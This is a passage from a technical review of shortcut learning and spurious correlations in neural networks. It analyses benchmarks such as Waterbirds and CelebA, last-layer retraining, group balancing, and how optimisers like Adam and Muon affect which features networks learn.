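| blond man | 1,387 | 180 |

The first two rows of the next table are Luo and colleagues' averages over three runs. The last two are averages over five runs from *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*.

| training data | average accuracy | worst-group accuracy |
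|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 90.8% | 73.2% |
| CelebA | 95.5% | 44.6% |
| Waterbirds | 93.6% | 74.9% |
| Waterbirds without the 240 minority images | 68.4% | 33.4% |

The last two averages count every test image equally, and half the test images belong to the minority groups. At λ_T = 0.5, the core correlation is twice the average accuracy minus 1, which gives 0.87 with the minority images in training and 0.37 without them. In the first case, the minority accuracy must be at least 87.2%, because the majority accuracy can't exceed 100%. That network therefore mostly uses the bird, despite the poor result on its worst group.

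Removing 5% of the training images was enough to make the network rely mainly on the background, but it still exceeded the 50% accuracy it would get from the background alone. At λ = 0, the labels give no reason to prefer the bird to the background, so any remaining reliance on the bird must come from the network's architecture, pretraining or training method.

Sagawa and colleagues' 60.0% accuracy on the worst group is much lower than the recent figures, which suggests that worst-group accuracy depends heavily on the details of ordinary training. The background-swapping experiments used validation accuracy to decide when to stop training. If they used the standard Waterbirds validation set, where each type of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, then data resembling the target helped them reach 74.9%.

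In CelebA, by contrast, average accuracy doesn't reveal the failure on the worst group, because the training and test data have nearly the same group proportions. Blond men make up 0.9% of the images in both, so the average stays at 95.5% even though the network misclassifies most blond men.

It isn't clear how much of the CelebA failure is due to gender. Only 15% of the training images show blond people, so a network that leans towards "not blond" would also do badly on blond men. The accuracy on blond women would help separate the two causes. Puli and colleagues' runs on the same dataset showed that tuning also matters.

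### When the groups themselves change

The formula for target accuracy no longer applies if the examples within a group change, because the group accuracies then change too. For example, if the core feature is fainter or noisier in the target, $c$ falls while the pure shortcut's accuracy stays at 1 − λ_T, so the shortcut is the better choice for a wider range of targets.

When a network uses both features, a harmless shortcut can start causing errors if the core feature weakens. At time 10, the equal-sized linear classifier with λ = 0.1 would misclassify minority examples if the core feature shrank below 46% of its original size. By time 1,000, that threshold falls to 17%. Longer training therefore makes the classifier more robust to this kind of shift, even though its accuracy on the source was already perfect.

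Jo and colleagues (2025) point out that small groups are especially vulnerable to changes within the group, because a few training examples may not represent it well. Their method allows each group's distribution to move by a distance proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_g}$, where $n_g$ is the group's size in the training set. In Waterbirds, this allows waterbirds on land to move about eight times as far as landbirds on land. They also report that existing robust methods failed when they changed only the split between training and test sets, so that the minority group differed between the two.

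The spurious feature can also take values in the target data that never occurred in the source. Barsbey and colleagues' definition covers this case, since it requires only that the feature's distribution for a given label changes. In the MetaShift benchmark, the training set has 348 cats on beds, 202 cats on sofas, 124 dogs with benches and 350 dogs with bikes, while the test set has 201 cats and 259 dogs, all with shelves. No test image belongs to either the majority or the minority, so λ_T has no meaning. Luo and colleagues report an average accuracy of 77.4% and a worst-group accuracy of 64.2% for ordinary training. The gap might arise because the network treats shelves as more like the backgrounds of one animal than of the other, but with 1,024 training images, the network may also not have learned the animals well.

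Target data can also pair familiar backgrounds with different classes. Spawrious contains computer-generated images of four dog breeds on six backgrounds. In its one-to-one version, 90% of each breed's training images have a background specific to that breed, and the other 10% have a background that all four breeds share. The test images swap the breed-specific backgrounds among the breeds. The training images with the shared background show that background doesn't determine breed, but no training image shows a breed on its test background.

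With ordinary training, *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* reports the following accuracies for three sets of pairings:

| Spawrious, one-to-one | average | worst group |
|---|---|---|
| easy | 93.3% | 89.1% |
| medium | 80.8% | 34.5% |
| hard | 87.9% | 71.7% |

The training proportions are the same in all three, so the minority share can't explain the large differences. The differences must depend on which breeds are paired with which backgrounds.

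### Failure through features that don't predict the label

A network can even fail because of a feature that has no correlation with the label in the source. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Contamination*, prove this for a two-layer ReLU network. Each input in their data is a sum of many feature vectors $m_j$, all of length 1 and at right angles to each other:

$$x = y\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{core}} z_j m_j + \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{background}} z_j m_j.$$

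In the source data, the strengths $z_j$ are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. In the target data, the core features have the same distribution as in the source, but the strengths of the background features lie between −1 and 0. In both, the label $y$ sets the sign of every core feature and is independent of the background features. A network that used only the core features would therefore perform equally well on both.

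Training nevertheless gives the background weight. Early on, many of the neurons come to specialise: a neuron is active on nearly all examples of one class and on almost none of the other. Examples of the neuron's own class push its weights towards their background features, and examples of the other class push the other way, but only examples that activate the neuron push at all. The push on a background feature is therefore approximately proportional to

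$$\mathbb{E}[z_j]\,\big(p_{own} - p_{other}\big),$$

where the two $p$'s are the probabilities that the neuron is active on each class. They start out about equal, and the pushes cancel. Once the neuron specialises, nothing cancels the push from its own class, so its background weights grow along with its core weights.

Suppose the core features contribute 1 to a specialised neuron's weighted sum on its own class and −1 on the other, and the background contributes 0.6 on both in the source data. The sum is then 1.6 on the neuron's own class and −0.4 on the other, which the ReLU turns into 0. In the target data, the background contributes −0.6, so the sum on the neuron's own class drops to 0.4. If the background were twice as strong, that sum would be −0.2 and the neuron would output 0, even though the core features hadn't changed.

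Zhang and colleagues prove that the loss tends to zero on the source but, up to logarithmic factors, stays at a constant level on the target. They use the hinge loss and weight decay, and train only the hidden layer. The theorem concerns the loss rather than the error rate, and the loss can be high even when predictions are correct. In the example, the right neurons become weaker but the wrong ones don't switch on, so the margin shrinks towards zero without turning negative. Errors would then depend on the rest of the network.

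This differs from a shortcut, which gains weight because it predicts the label, whereas the background is unrelated to the label. Linear classifiers learn shortcuts readily, but Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer linear network gives the background almost no weight, because without the ReLU the gradient contributions from the two classes always cancel. Comparing groups in the source wouldn't expose the problem, since the background values that cause the errors don't occur there.

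The noise coordinates in the XOR example shouldn't cause this kind of failure, because they are +1 and −1 equally often, so their average is zero and the push disappears. By the same reasoning, subtracting the average from every input should remove most of the effect in Zhang and colleagues' model. The effect might still arise inside deeper networks, because the outputs of a ReLU layer are never negative and so enter the next layer with positive averages.

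The effect also appeared in simulations with other activation functions and optimisers. In a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 images with red borders unrelated to the class, the learned features differed visibly in colour from those learned without the borders. This supports the idea that deep networks pick up irrelevant features, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy they lose as a result.

The evidence that contamination matters in practice is more indirect. Zhang and colleagues trained new networks to reproduce the internal features of pretrained networks that cope well with shifted data, such as the image model CLIP. The new networks did about as well as the originals on the source data. On shifted versions of ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, they closed only about half the robustness gap between standard networks and the pretrained ones. Zhang and colleagues argue that spurious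 correlations can't explain this, because any in the copied features should affect both networks similarly. That argument isn't conclusive, because a new network could learn a shortcut to the features instead of to the label, matching them on source images by using cues that happen to accompany them there.

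## Has the network learned the core feature even when its predictions ignore it?

A network's predictions depend on what its hidden layers compute and on how its last layer weights the results. If accuracy on the minority group is low, the hidden layers may never have learned the core feature, or they may have learned it but the last layer gives it too little weight.

Both can happen in the XOR example. Take a hidden layer with the two neurons that compute $x_3$ and the four that compute XOR, and let the output be

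$$f(x) = 2.2\,x_3 + 0.5\,f^\star(x).$$

Every minority example then has margin 0.5 − 2.2 = −1.7, so the network gets all of them wrong. But with different output weights, the same six neurons could compute XOR exactly. A hidden layer with only the two $x_3$ neurons would give the same predictions as the original network on every input, but no choice of output weights could recover XOR from it.

### How a decoding test works

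A decoding test distinguishes these cases. Researchers freeze the hidden layers, discard the last layer and fit a new linear classifier, usually logistic regression, to the hidden layers' outputs. They use data with equal-sized groups because a classifier fitted on source data could pick up the shortcut again. If the new classifier is accurate on fresh examples from every group, the hidden layers encode the core feature in a form a linear classifier can use.

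A good score is evidence that training taught the network the feature only if it beats the score of an untrained network. A wide hidden layer with random weights also carries some information about XOR, which new output weights can extract given enough examples. A poor score is ambiguous too, since the information may be present in a form that isn't linear. For example, the raw inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ determine the label completely, yet logistic regression on them stays at chance.

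### Recovering the bird

Last-layer retraining turns the decoding test into a remedy. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson introduced it as Deep Feature Reweighting in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022). They first tested how well ResNet50s pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on Waterbirds could recognise the same birds on a plain grey background.

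| training images | worst group, ordinary backgrounds | worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.5 | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| λ = 0.05 | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| λ = 0 | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The networks recognised the birds about equally well at every λ, but the background overrode the bird in many of their predictions. (Removing the shortcut isn't always a clean test, however. In images that stack a digit on another picture, a blank top half may itself look like a 1, which has fewer white pixels than a 0.)

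The retraining procedure starts with ordinary training on the source data, which needs no group labels. Kirichenko and colleagues then took a held-out set with known groups, kept every example of the smallest group and drew the same number from each other group. They fitted a logistic regression to the hidden layers' outputs on this balanced set, with a penalty that can remove irrelevant features. They repeated the fit ten times with different random subsets and averaged the weights.

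The table compares the result with group DRO, which trains the whole network to reduce the loss on the group where it is highest and needs a group label for every training example. The task in MultiNLI is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and negation words such as "never" are the shortcut.

| dataset | ordinary training, worst group | after retraining, worst group | group DRO, worst group | average, before and after retraining |
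|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% | 98.1%, 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% | 95.3%, 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% | 82.8%, 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% | 92.1%, 87.2% |

Some drop in the averages is expected, because they weight the groups by their share of the source data, where the shortcut helps. On the worst group, changing one layer did about as well as group DRO, except on MultiNLI, where it was three points worse.

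Retraining on examples from the network's training set worked less well than retraining on held-out ones. One likely reason is that the network has memorised some of its minority training examples, so they no longer show which features carry over to new data. Still, Qiu and colleagues found that retraining on the original training set improved robustness considerably when they penalised the weights heavily.

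Retraining the last layer can't create features that the hidden layers lack. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify an object by its texture when texture and shape conflict, and a standard ResNet50 follows the shape in 21.4% of such cases. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34.0% by retraining the last layer on images without natural textures. A network trained on those images from the start reaches 81.4%.

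### How much did training on the source contribute?

If group DRO improved the hidden layers, its advantage over ordinary training should survive retraining the last layer. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) tested this on six datasets in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*. On Waterbirds, ordinary training reached 68.8% accuracy on the worst group and group DRO reached 90.6%. After they retrained the last layer of each network, the figures were 91.1% and 90%. Neither group DRO nor the other methods they tried kept an advantage of more than one or two points on any dataset. Retraining did not improve the best group DRO networks, except on satellite images, where the held-out data were also more recent than the training data. Group DRO seems to work mainly by finding better weights for features that ordinary training also learns.

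But the network may have inherited the bird features from pretraining. Izmailov and colleagues also fitted only a last layer on the pretrained ResNet50, without training the hidden layers on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy was 88.2%, compared with 92.9% when they trained the hidden layers too. A larger pretrained network scored 94% without that training and 94.3% with it. Success on Waterbirds therefore shows that training on biased data leaves the bird features intact, but it is little evidence of whether such training can produce them.

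On the other image datasets, training the hidden layers improved the decoding score of every model. Models that started from random weights again did poorly on Waterbirds, and also did poorly on the satellite images. On CelebA, which has about 34 times as many training images as Waterbirds, they came much closer to the pretrained models. This fits the suspicion that Waterbirds is too small for a network to learn to recognize the birds from scratch.

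Kirichenko and colleagues' stacked images are better evidence because the networks started from random weights. The top half of each image showed a 0 or a 1, which served as the shortcut. The bottom half held the core feature: a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. For all three core features, the decoding score with λ at 0.05 or 0.01 nearly matched the accuracy of a network trained on the bottom half alone, so even a 1% minority was enough for the hidden layers to learn the core feature well.

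### Separate neurons for the two features

Retraining can remove the shortcut without weakening the core feature only if the hidden layer represents the two separately. If each neuron mixed them, lowering the weight on one would also lower the weight on the other.

Qiu and colleagues found that, late in training on parities and staircases, the neurons in their two-layer networks had split into two groups, one with its largest weights on the spurious coordinates and the other on the core coordinates. Nearly all the spurious neurons stayed as they were, while the core neurons emerged gradually. In image networks, a neuron's role is harder to read from its weights, so the researchers retrained the last layer twice, once to predict the core feature and once to predict the spurious one. Very few neurons had large weights in both fits.

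One proposed explanation for why retraining works is that it shrinks the output weights of the spurious neurons relative to those of the core neurons. The measured ratio of spurious to core weights did fall substantially. Retraining improved results most early in training, when the core feature was present but still weak compared with the spurious one.

LaBonte and Muthukumar saw the same division in their XOR simulations with ten neurons and a fixed λ that was not too small. The neurons with large XOR weights were exactly those with small weights on $x_3$, and a larger λ produced more of them.

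Neither paper proves that the groups form. Qiu and colleagues assume two separate subnetworks in their analysis of late training, and they say that proving the two stay separate is particularly difficult. LaBonte and Muthukumar's idealised calculation follows one neuron that contains both features, so it can't describe neurons splitting into groups. They suggest studying infinitely wide networks, where one can track the whole distribution of neurons.

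Their main theorem, in which λ shrinks towards zero, describes a case where retraining should fail, although they don't draw this conclusion. By the end of Phase II, $x_3$ determines which neurons are active on nearly every input, and an active ReLU neuron outputs a weighted sum of the inputs. The network therefore computes one linear function of the inputs for $x_3 = +1$ and another for $x_3 = -1$, whatever the new output weights are. On balanced data the XOR label is uncorrelated with every coordinate in both cases, so logistic regression would stay close to chance. So the hidden layer lacks the core feature, at least in any form that a new last layer could use. Retraining can succeed only once $x_3$ no longer determines whether some of the neurons are active, as happened in the simulations with weaker correlations.

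### Why the network keeps the shortcut

Qiu and colleagues found that networks keep the spurious feature even after learning the core feature. When the spurious correlation was strong, a linear classifier could still decode the spurious feature from the hidden layer after long training, and the output weights of the neurons that encode it stayed large. Adding a regularisation penalty to the loss didn't change this.

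The logistic loss explains why. Suppose the core neurons contribute a margin $\gamma_c$ to every example, while the spurious neurons add $\gamma_s$ in the majority group and subtract it in the minority group. The average loss is

$$(1-\lambda)\log\!\big(1+e^{-(\gamma_c+\gamma_s)}\big) + \lambda\log\!\big(1+e^{-(\gamma_c-\gamma_s)}\big).$$

If $\gamma_s$ were zero, all examples would have the same margin and would pull on the weights equally hard. At λ = 0.1, the majority would then outweigh the minority by nine to one and push $\gamma_s$ up again. It stops rising when the two pulls balance:

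$$\frac{1-\lambda}{1+e^{\gamma_c+\gamma_s}} = \frac{\lambda}{1+e^{\gamma_c-\gamma_s}}.$$

For λ = 0.1 and $\gamma_c = 2$, the solution is $\gamma_s = 1.28$. The majority margin is then 3.28 and the minority margin 0.72, so the network classifies both groups in these data correctly. The shortcut still lowers the loss, from 0.127 without it to 0.073, because it makes the network more confident about the 90% of examples in the majority group. As long as the core margin is finite and λ is below 1/2, the best $\gamma_s$ is positive.

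At λ = 1/2, the pulls cancel at $\gamma_s = 0$. Retraining the last layer on balanced data therefore does not favor the shortcut, even though the spurious neurons remain in the hidden layer.

Qiu and colleagues report an exception at weak correlations. When the shortcut agreed with the label in only about 60% of the examples (λ = 0.4), both the decoding score for the spurious feature and the total weight of the spurious neurons fell as the network learned the core feature. The loss formula explains only part of this. At $\gamma_c = 2$ the loss is still lowest at a positive $\gamma_s$ of 0.23, down from 0.41 before the network learned the core feature, and at λ = 0.1 the best $\gamma_s$ falls by about the same proportion, from 2.2 to 1.28. However, at λ = 0.4 keeping the shortcut lowers the loss by only 0.003, about a twentieth of the reduction at λ = 0.1. This may be too little to stop other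 effects of training from shrinking the spurious neurons' weights.

On images, Izmailov and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict the spurious feature itself. After a network had ordinary training on Waterbirds, these classifiers could still decode the background with a worst-group accuracy of about 91%. Training had no clear effect on how easily the background could be decoded, but on CelebA it made gender harder to decode for many of the models.

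### When the correlation is perfect

At λ = 0, no training example penalises the shortcut. Shah and colleagues found that networks trained on such data gave the same predictions whichever vehicle accompanied the digit. Several later studies found traces of the complex feature inside similar networks, which might seem to contradict that result.

Kirichenko and colleagues also trained on their stacked images at λ = 0. The networks scored 0% on the worst group, as Shah and colleagues had found. But a linear classifier applied to the same networks could identify with high accuracy whether the bottom half showed a 7 or a 9, or a coat or a dress. It was less accurate on cars and trucks, the hardest core feature and the one Shah and colleagues had used. Kirichenko and colleagues also ran a separate baseline, which they interpret as confirming that the networks had learned something about the core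 feature.

This pattern would make sense if networks learn a little of every feature before the shortcut's margins grow. In the XOR example, the core weights grow almost normally for the first 50 steps. A moderately easy core feature could become readable in that time, while the network would barely have begun to learn a hard one.

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis, tests a small fully connected network on the same digits and vehicles. Swapping the digit while keeping the label raised the error to nearly 100%, while swapping the vehicle had almost no effect. The two largest components of the first layer's weight matrix clearly detected the digit and responded little to the vehicle. The thesis then trains further networks in rounds, each time preventing the weights from using the main directions of the earlier rounds. A stronger response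 to the vehicle appeared in these later rounds but not in ordinary training.

A linear classifier on the middle layers of five early-round networks distinguished cars from trucks with 65.1% accuracy. For five late-round networks, accuracy was 69.3%, with an uncertainty of about four points. The early group includes networks from after the first round, so 65.1% doesn't measure the effect of ordinary training alone. According to the thesis, both figures are also probably too high because the classifier was nearly as large as the original network. Without the score of an untrained network, it is hard to tell how much of the 65.1% comes from learning and how much from pixel information that passes through any set of weights.

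*Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (Du, 2023) changed the task so that the digit only partly determined the label. The labels were four kinds of object. In training, the digit 1 appeared with automobiles and cats, and the digit 2 appeared with trucks and dogs, so the network had to use the object to choose between the two classes that each digit allowed. The test images combined every digit with every object.

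The network behaved like a decision tree that splits on the digit first. When the digit was 1, it predicted "automobile" or "cat" 99.7% of the time and classified 99% of dogs as cats. Its overall accuracy was 49% because half of the test images paired an object with the wrong digit. But it confused vehicles with animals in only about 3% of cases. It had learned to tell vehicles from animals, which the digit alone could not do, and relied on the digit to choose between the classes within each group.

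Retraining the last layer raised the accuracy to 68%, while a network trained on the objects alone reached 88%. The hidden layers carried some information about the distinction that the digit had made unnecessary, but much less than ordinary training on the objects would have given them. If they had encoded only the difference between vehicles and animals, retraining would have left the accuracy near 49%. When the retrained network got the broad category right, it also chose the right class within it about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance and 89% for the network trained on objects alone. Du concludes that retraining isn't enough when the correlation is perfect.

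These findings don't conflict with Shah and colleagues' findings, because Shah and colleagues' test measured only predictions. Du agrees and checked this directly. When the digit alone determined the label, the network was 99% accurate whatever object came with it. Du's main experiment doesn't test Shah and colleagues' setting, because in that experiment the network needed the object to fit the training labels. It is still unclear how much of a hard core feature a network learns at λ = 0, beyond what random weights already pass on.

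### When the core feature is noisy

In most of these experiments, the core feature predicts the label almost perfectly. *Freeze then Train* (Ye, Zou and Zhang, 2023) analyses last-layer retraining for two-layer networks without assuming this. According to Du's summary, the paper proves that the network learns the core feature well only if the labels contain little noise that the core feature can't explain.

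Suppose the recorded label in the XOR example differs from $-x_1x_2$ in 20% of the source data but from $x_3$ in only 10%. The shortcut is then both simpler and more accurate, so training is less likely to build XOR neurons, and new output weights can't make up for neurons that never formed. This might be one reason worst-group accuracy was only 70% after retraining on CivilComments, where people can reasonably disagree about which comments are toxic. Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments don't separate this from other causes, such as overlapping groups or a core feature that is hard to learn.

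## Which changes to training shift the preference, and what do they show about its cause?

In the two-layer account, the shortcut gets larger gradient updates at the start of training, then comes to determine when the neurons activate, and finally gives majority examples such large margins that little gradient remains. Changes to the data, the optimiser or the network alter only some of these causes, so they can serve as tests of the account.

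### Balancing the groups

The initial push on $x_3$ is $a(\tfrac12-\lambda)$, which is zero when the groups are balanced (λ = 1/2). The push on the XOR weights doesn't depend on λ. If this account is right, balancing the groups should remove the preference for the shortcut.

Yang and colleagues report worst-group accuracy with and without balancing on four image datasets. In their coloured-digit dataset, the colour disagrees with the class in only 0.5% of the training images. UrbanCars contains images of city and country cars, with two shortcuts: the background and a second object such as a fireplug or a cow.

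| dataset | ordinary training | balanced classes | balanced groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| coloured digits | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% |
| Waterbirds | 62.6% | 62.8% | 86.3% |
| CelebA | 47.7% | 46.1% | 85.0% |
| UrbanCars | 28.4% | 33.7% | 73.9% |

In CelebA, a general lean towards "not blond" might also explain the poor accuracy on blond men. The middle column controls for this. Balancing the classes didn't help, while balancing the groups nearly doubled the accuracy, so the correlation with gender seems to be the main cause.

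One way to balance the groups is to reweight the examples so that both groups have the same total weight. At λ = 0.1, the loss of each minority example is multiplied by 5 and that of each majority example by 0.56. The other way is to discard majority examples until the groups are equally large.

In online SGD, reweighting should work better than discarding examples. The weighted gradient equals the gradient at λ = 1/2 on average, but it is noisier because a few examples carry much of the weight. A weighted batch of 5,000 is roughly as precise as a balanced batch of $4\lambda(1-\lambda)\cdot 5{,}000 = 1{,}800$, whereas discarding leaves only 1,000 examples.

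On a fixed training set, discarding majority examples can work better than reweighting, even though it loses data. Once a network can fit every example, the example weights hardly affect where training ends, which depends instead on how many examples each solution must memorise. In the linear model of Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, the core feature has the wrong sign for 16% of the examples. With 10,000 examples and λ = 0.05, a classifier that uses the core feature must memorise about 1,600 examples, while one that uses the shortcut must memorise only the 500 in the minority. Reweighting changes neither number. Discarding leaves 1,000 examples, of which the core classifier must memorise 160 and the shortcut classifier still 500, so using the core feature now requires less memorisation.

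Reweighting should still work if training stops before the network has memorised the minority examples. Discarding examples to equalise all four groups would leave only 224 of the 4,795 images in Waterbirds and 5,548 of the 162,770 in CelebA, which may be too few for a network that has to learn the core feature from scratch.

### Finding the minority without group labels

Balancing requires knowing which examples belong to the minority. If the network learns the shortcut first, its own early mistakes should show this. Just Train Twice, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2021, uses those mistakes directly:

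1. Train a network in the ordinary way and stop early.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies.
3. Add extra copies of these examples to the training set.
4. Train a new network on the enlarged set.

This would work almost perfectly in the XOR example at the end of Phase I. The network outputs the sign of $x_3$, so at λ = 0.1 it misclassifies only the minority tenth of the data. Adding eight extra copies of each misclassified example would balance the groups.

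SPARE, the method of Yang and colleagues, uses the size of the outputs and not just the errors:

1. Train for a short time, often only one or two passes through the data.
2. Within each class, sort the examples into clusters by the network's output. A standard measure of how well clusters separate determines their number.
3. Give each example in a cluster of size $m$ a sampling weight of $m^{-r}$.
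4. Train on batches drawn with these weights.

The exponent $r$ also depends on how well the clusters separate. At $r = 1$, training draws from every cluster equally often. At $r = 2$, it draws more often from smaller clusters. If the clusters matched the true groups in Waterbirds, it would draw landbirds on water 19 times as often as landbirds on land.

Their theory gives two periods in which the clusters should match the groups. The first is the nearly linear start of training. The second comes after on the order of $d\log(d)/\eta$ steps, when the linear approximation of the network has converged. For majority examples, the core feature's contribution to the output is then at most about

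$$\sqrt2\,\frac{R_s}{R_c},$$

where $R_s$ and $R_c$ are the noise in the spurious and core features relative to their size. A shortcut with much less noise than the core feature therefore dominates the output. Like LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem, this later result requires the minority's share of the data to shrink, here as the training set grows.

Both methods helped considerably, as their worst-group accuracies show:

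| dataset | Just Train Twice | SPARE |
|---|---|---|
| coloured digits | 74.5% | 83.0% |
| Waterbirds | 83.1% | 91.6% |
| CelebA | 81.5% | 90.3% |
| UrbanCars | 55.8% | 76.9% |

SPARE found its clusters after one or two passes, which supports the claim that these networks learn the shortcut early. But its accuracy depends on more than how well it finds the minority, since it also beat balancing with the true group labels. On Waterbirds, combining SPARE's clusters with the copying step of Just Train Twice gave 86.2%. Better clusters thus account for about 3 points of the 8.5-point gap between the two methods, and the way of sampling accounts for the rest. For these benchmarks, Yang and colleagues also used validation images with known groups to choose when to cluster.

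Restricted ImageNet, a set of photographs in nine broad classes, had no such labels at first. After a ResNet50 had been trained from scratch for eight passes over the data, one cluster within the insect class consisted of insects on green leaves, and the network mistook many frogs for insects. Training with SPARE raised accuracy on the minority group of frogs from 80.8% to 92.3%.

### When the shortcut has no phase of its own

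Qiu and colleagues argue that these methods succeed because the usual benchmarks have shortcuts much simpler than their core features. Their counterexample uses 60,000 examples with a degree-14 staircase as the core feature, a degree-10 staircase as the shortcut, and λ = 0.1. At every pass, they measured the overlap between the minority that each method inferred and the true one, defined as the number of examples in both sets divided by the number in at least one. This overlap, which is 1 for a perfect match, stayed below 0.5 throughout training for both Just Train Twice and SPARE.

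The overlap can be low even when the network clearly relies on the shortcut. Suppose an early network classifies 90% of the majority and 50% of the minority correctly. Among 10,000 examples with λ = 0.1, it misclassifies 900 from the majority and 500 from the minority. The overlap is then 500/1,900, or 0.26. Most of the examples that Just Train Twice would copy are hard majority examples.

SPARE's theory doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the core feature contributes equally to every example of a class. In a staircase, a network first learns a single core coordinate, which agrees with the label in only about 60% of the examples. Outputs within a class then vary with both this coordinate and the shortcut, so the clusters reflect both.

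Qiu and colleagues retrained with the best minority group that any early network had produced, but worst-group accuracy was 42%, no better than with ordinary training. Retraining also brought no improvement on images of cats or dogs stacked above trucks or cars, where worst-group accuracy was 53%. In the staircase task, ordinary training reached a core correlation of 0.56, and none of the debiasing methods exceeded 0.28. Retraining only the last layer on balanced data reached 0.62, so the hidden layer contained usable core features.

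These failures agree with the gradient calculations for the two-layer network, which give the shortcut no large head start over a staircase.

### Adam

Adam is the optimiser most widely used to train large networks. It divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient. Without the running averages, only the sign of the gradient remains:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_w L).$$

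With Adam, a weight with a small but consistent gradient moves as fast as one with a large gradient. If training prefers the spurious feature because its gradient is larger, Adam should weaken the preference.

*The Rich and the Simple*, by Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, proves this for a two-layer ReLU network with fixed output weights. In their data, one class is a Gaussian cluster on the horizontal axis. The other class has two clusters on the opposite side, one above the axis and one below. The horizontal coordinate is a linear feature and the vertical coordinate is a slab, much as in Shah and colleagues' theorem. Under gradient descent with infinitely small steps, every neuron ends up pointing along the horizontal axis, and the boundary is a straight line. Under the sign update, neurons with positive output weights end up pointing diagonally upwards or downwards, so the boundary bends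 and depends on both coordinates.

The loss in this proof is the negative of the margin, so every example has equal weight in the gradient, however well the network already classifies it. Gradient descent still does not learn the slab feature. A preference for the simpler feature can therefore arise without gradient starvation, from the direction of each neuron's gradient updates alone.

The proof assumes two input coordinates, unlimited data and no minority group. In the XOR example, a sign update should remove most of the shortcut's tenfold advantage in the initial push. But it would also move the weights on the noise coordinates by a full step at every update, in random directions, so the network might not learn XOR from less data.

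Their experiments cover more realistic cases. The first row of the table gives accuracy after they reversed the colours of a patch that had identified the class perfectly during training. The other rows give worst-group accuracy.

| data | network | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| digits with a patch, λ = 0 | two-layer | 66.6% | 86.0% |
| digit above vehicle, λ = 0.05 | ResNet-18 | 0.8% | 14.2% |
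| digit above vehicle, λ = 0.01 | ResNet-18 | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Waterbirds | pretrained ResNet50 | 74.4% | 76.0% |
| CelebA | pretrained ResNet50 | 67.6% | 77.2% |
| MultiNLI | pretrained BERT | 65.9% | 71.2% |
| CivilComments | pretrained BERT | 62.9% | 66.3% |

Adam did better than SGD in every row, but the preference mostly remained. The gain on Waterbirds was smaller than the variation between runs, and on CelebA Adam's accuracy had a standard deviation of 8 points. With smaller batches, the gain shrank to less than a point on CelebA but grew to 26 points on CivilComments. On CivilComments, SGD's average accuracy was also 11 points lower than Adam's, so SGD trained the language model poorly in general.

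The test closest to the XOR example used Boolean data, with a single coordinate as the shortcut (λ = 0.1) and a degree-8 staircase as the core feature. After last-layer retraining, a three-layer network had a core correlation of 0.51 when trained with SGD and 0.87 when trained with Adam. Adam also left less of the shortcut in the hidden layers (0.36, against 0.78 for SGD).

On the four benchmarks with pretrained networks, Adam generally worked best with much shorter running averages than usual, which make it more like the sign update. This supports the explanation based on update size.

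### Muon

Muon equalizes the size of updates across directions instead of across individual weights. If a weight matrix has gradient $G = USV^\top$, where the diagonal matrix $S$ contains the gradient's strength in each direction, Muon updates the weights by approximately $UV^\top$. The weights therefore move about equally far in strong and weak directions.

*To Use or not to Use Muon* compares how long gradient descent and a simplified Muon take to learn a component of strength $s$ in linear networks. Gradient descent takes time proportional to $1/s$, so it learns a component nine times as strong in one ninth of the time. The simplified Muon learns all components at the same speed, so it finishes the weaker ones first, and the time it takes is proportional to $\sqrt s$.

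In the experiment that added a spurious pixel to handwritten digits, the pixel's position always matched the label in training. In the test images, the pixel was in the position for a different digit. By the end of training, a convolutional network trained with SGD followed the digit more often than the pixel, while one trained with Muon followed the pixel more often. SGD also did better than Adam at its best point in training. Muon gained the advantage only when the pixel was brighter.

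This contradicts the claim that Adam and similar optimisers generally resist shortcuts, but it does not contradict the mechanism behind that claim. Equal growth rates help when the shortcut would otherwise grow faster, as with bright pixels and single coordinates. They hurt when the core feature would otherwise grow faster, as with faint pixels.

Evening out the rates also hurt generalization in a toy task with seven input formats and seven output formats, where training covered only 14 of the 49 combinations. A network trained with SGD learned the common rule and applied it to all 49. One trained with the simplified Muon reached an equally low training loss on the 14 but failed on most of the others.

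### Large learning rates

A larger learning rate can also reduce reliance on a shortcut, although it doesn't even out the updates. Barsbey and colleagues trained networks to 100% training accuracy at a range of learning rates and tested them on data in which the shortcut carried no information. The table gives the lowest and highest test accuracy over each range. Test accuracy generally rose with the learning rate until training became unstable.

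| data | λ | network | lowest | highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| parities | 0.1 | fully connected | 55.3% | 85.7% |
| coloured digits | 0.025 | fully connected | 72.7% | 76.1% |
| coloured digits | 0.025 | ResNet-18 | 68.3% | 91.5% |
| coloured digits | 0.025 | ResNet50 | 55.7% | 86.4% |
| two digits side by side | 0.025 | ResNet50 | 42.0% | 95.7% |
| digit above object, ten classes | 0.1 | ResNet-18 | 26.2% | 47.5% |

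The proposed explanation starts from a network that has learned the shortcut. Large steps make its outputs grow quickly, so it becomes very confident, even on the minority examples it gets wrong. The loss on the majority then shrinks exponentially while the loss on the minority keeps growing, so the minority comes to dominate each update, as it would if the data were reweighted in its favor.

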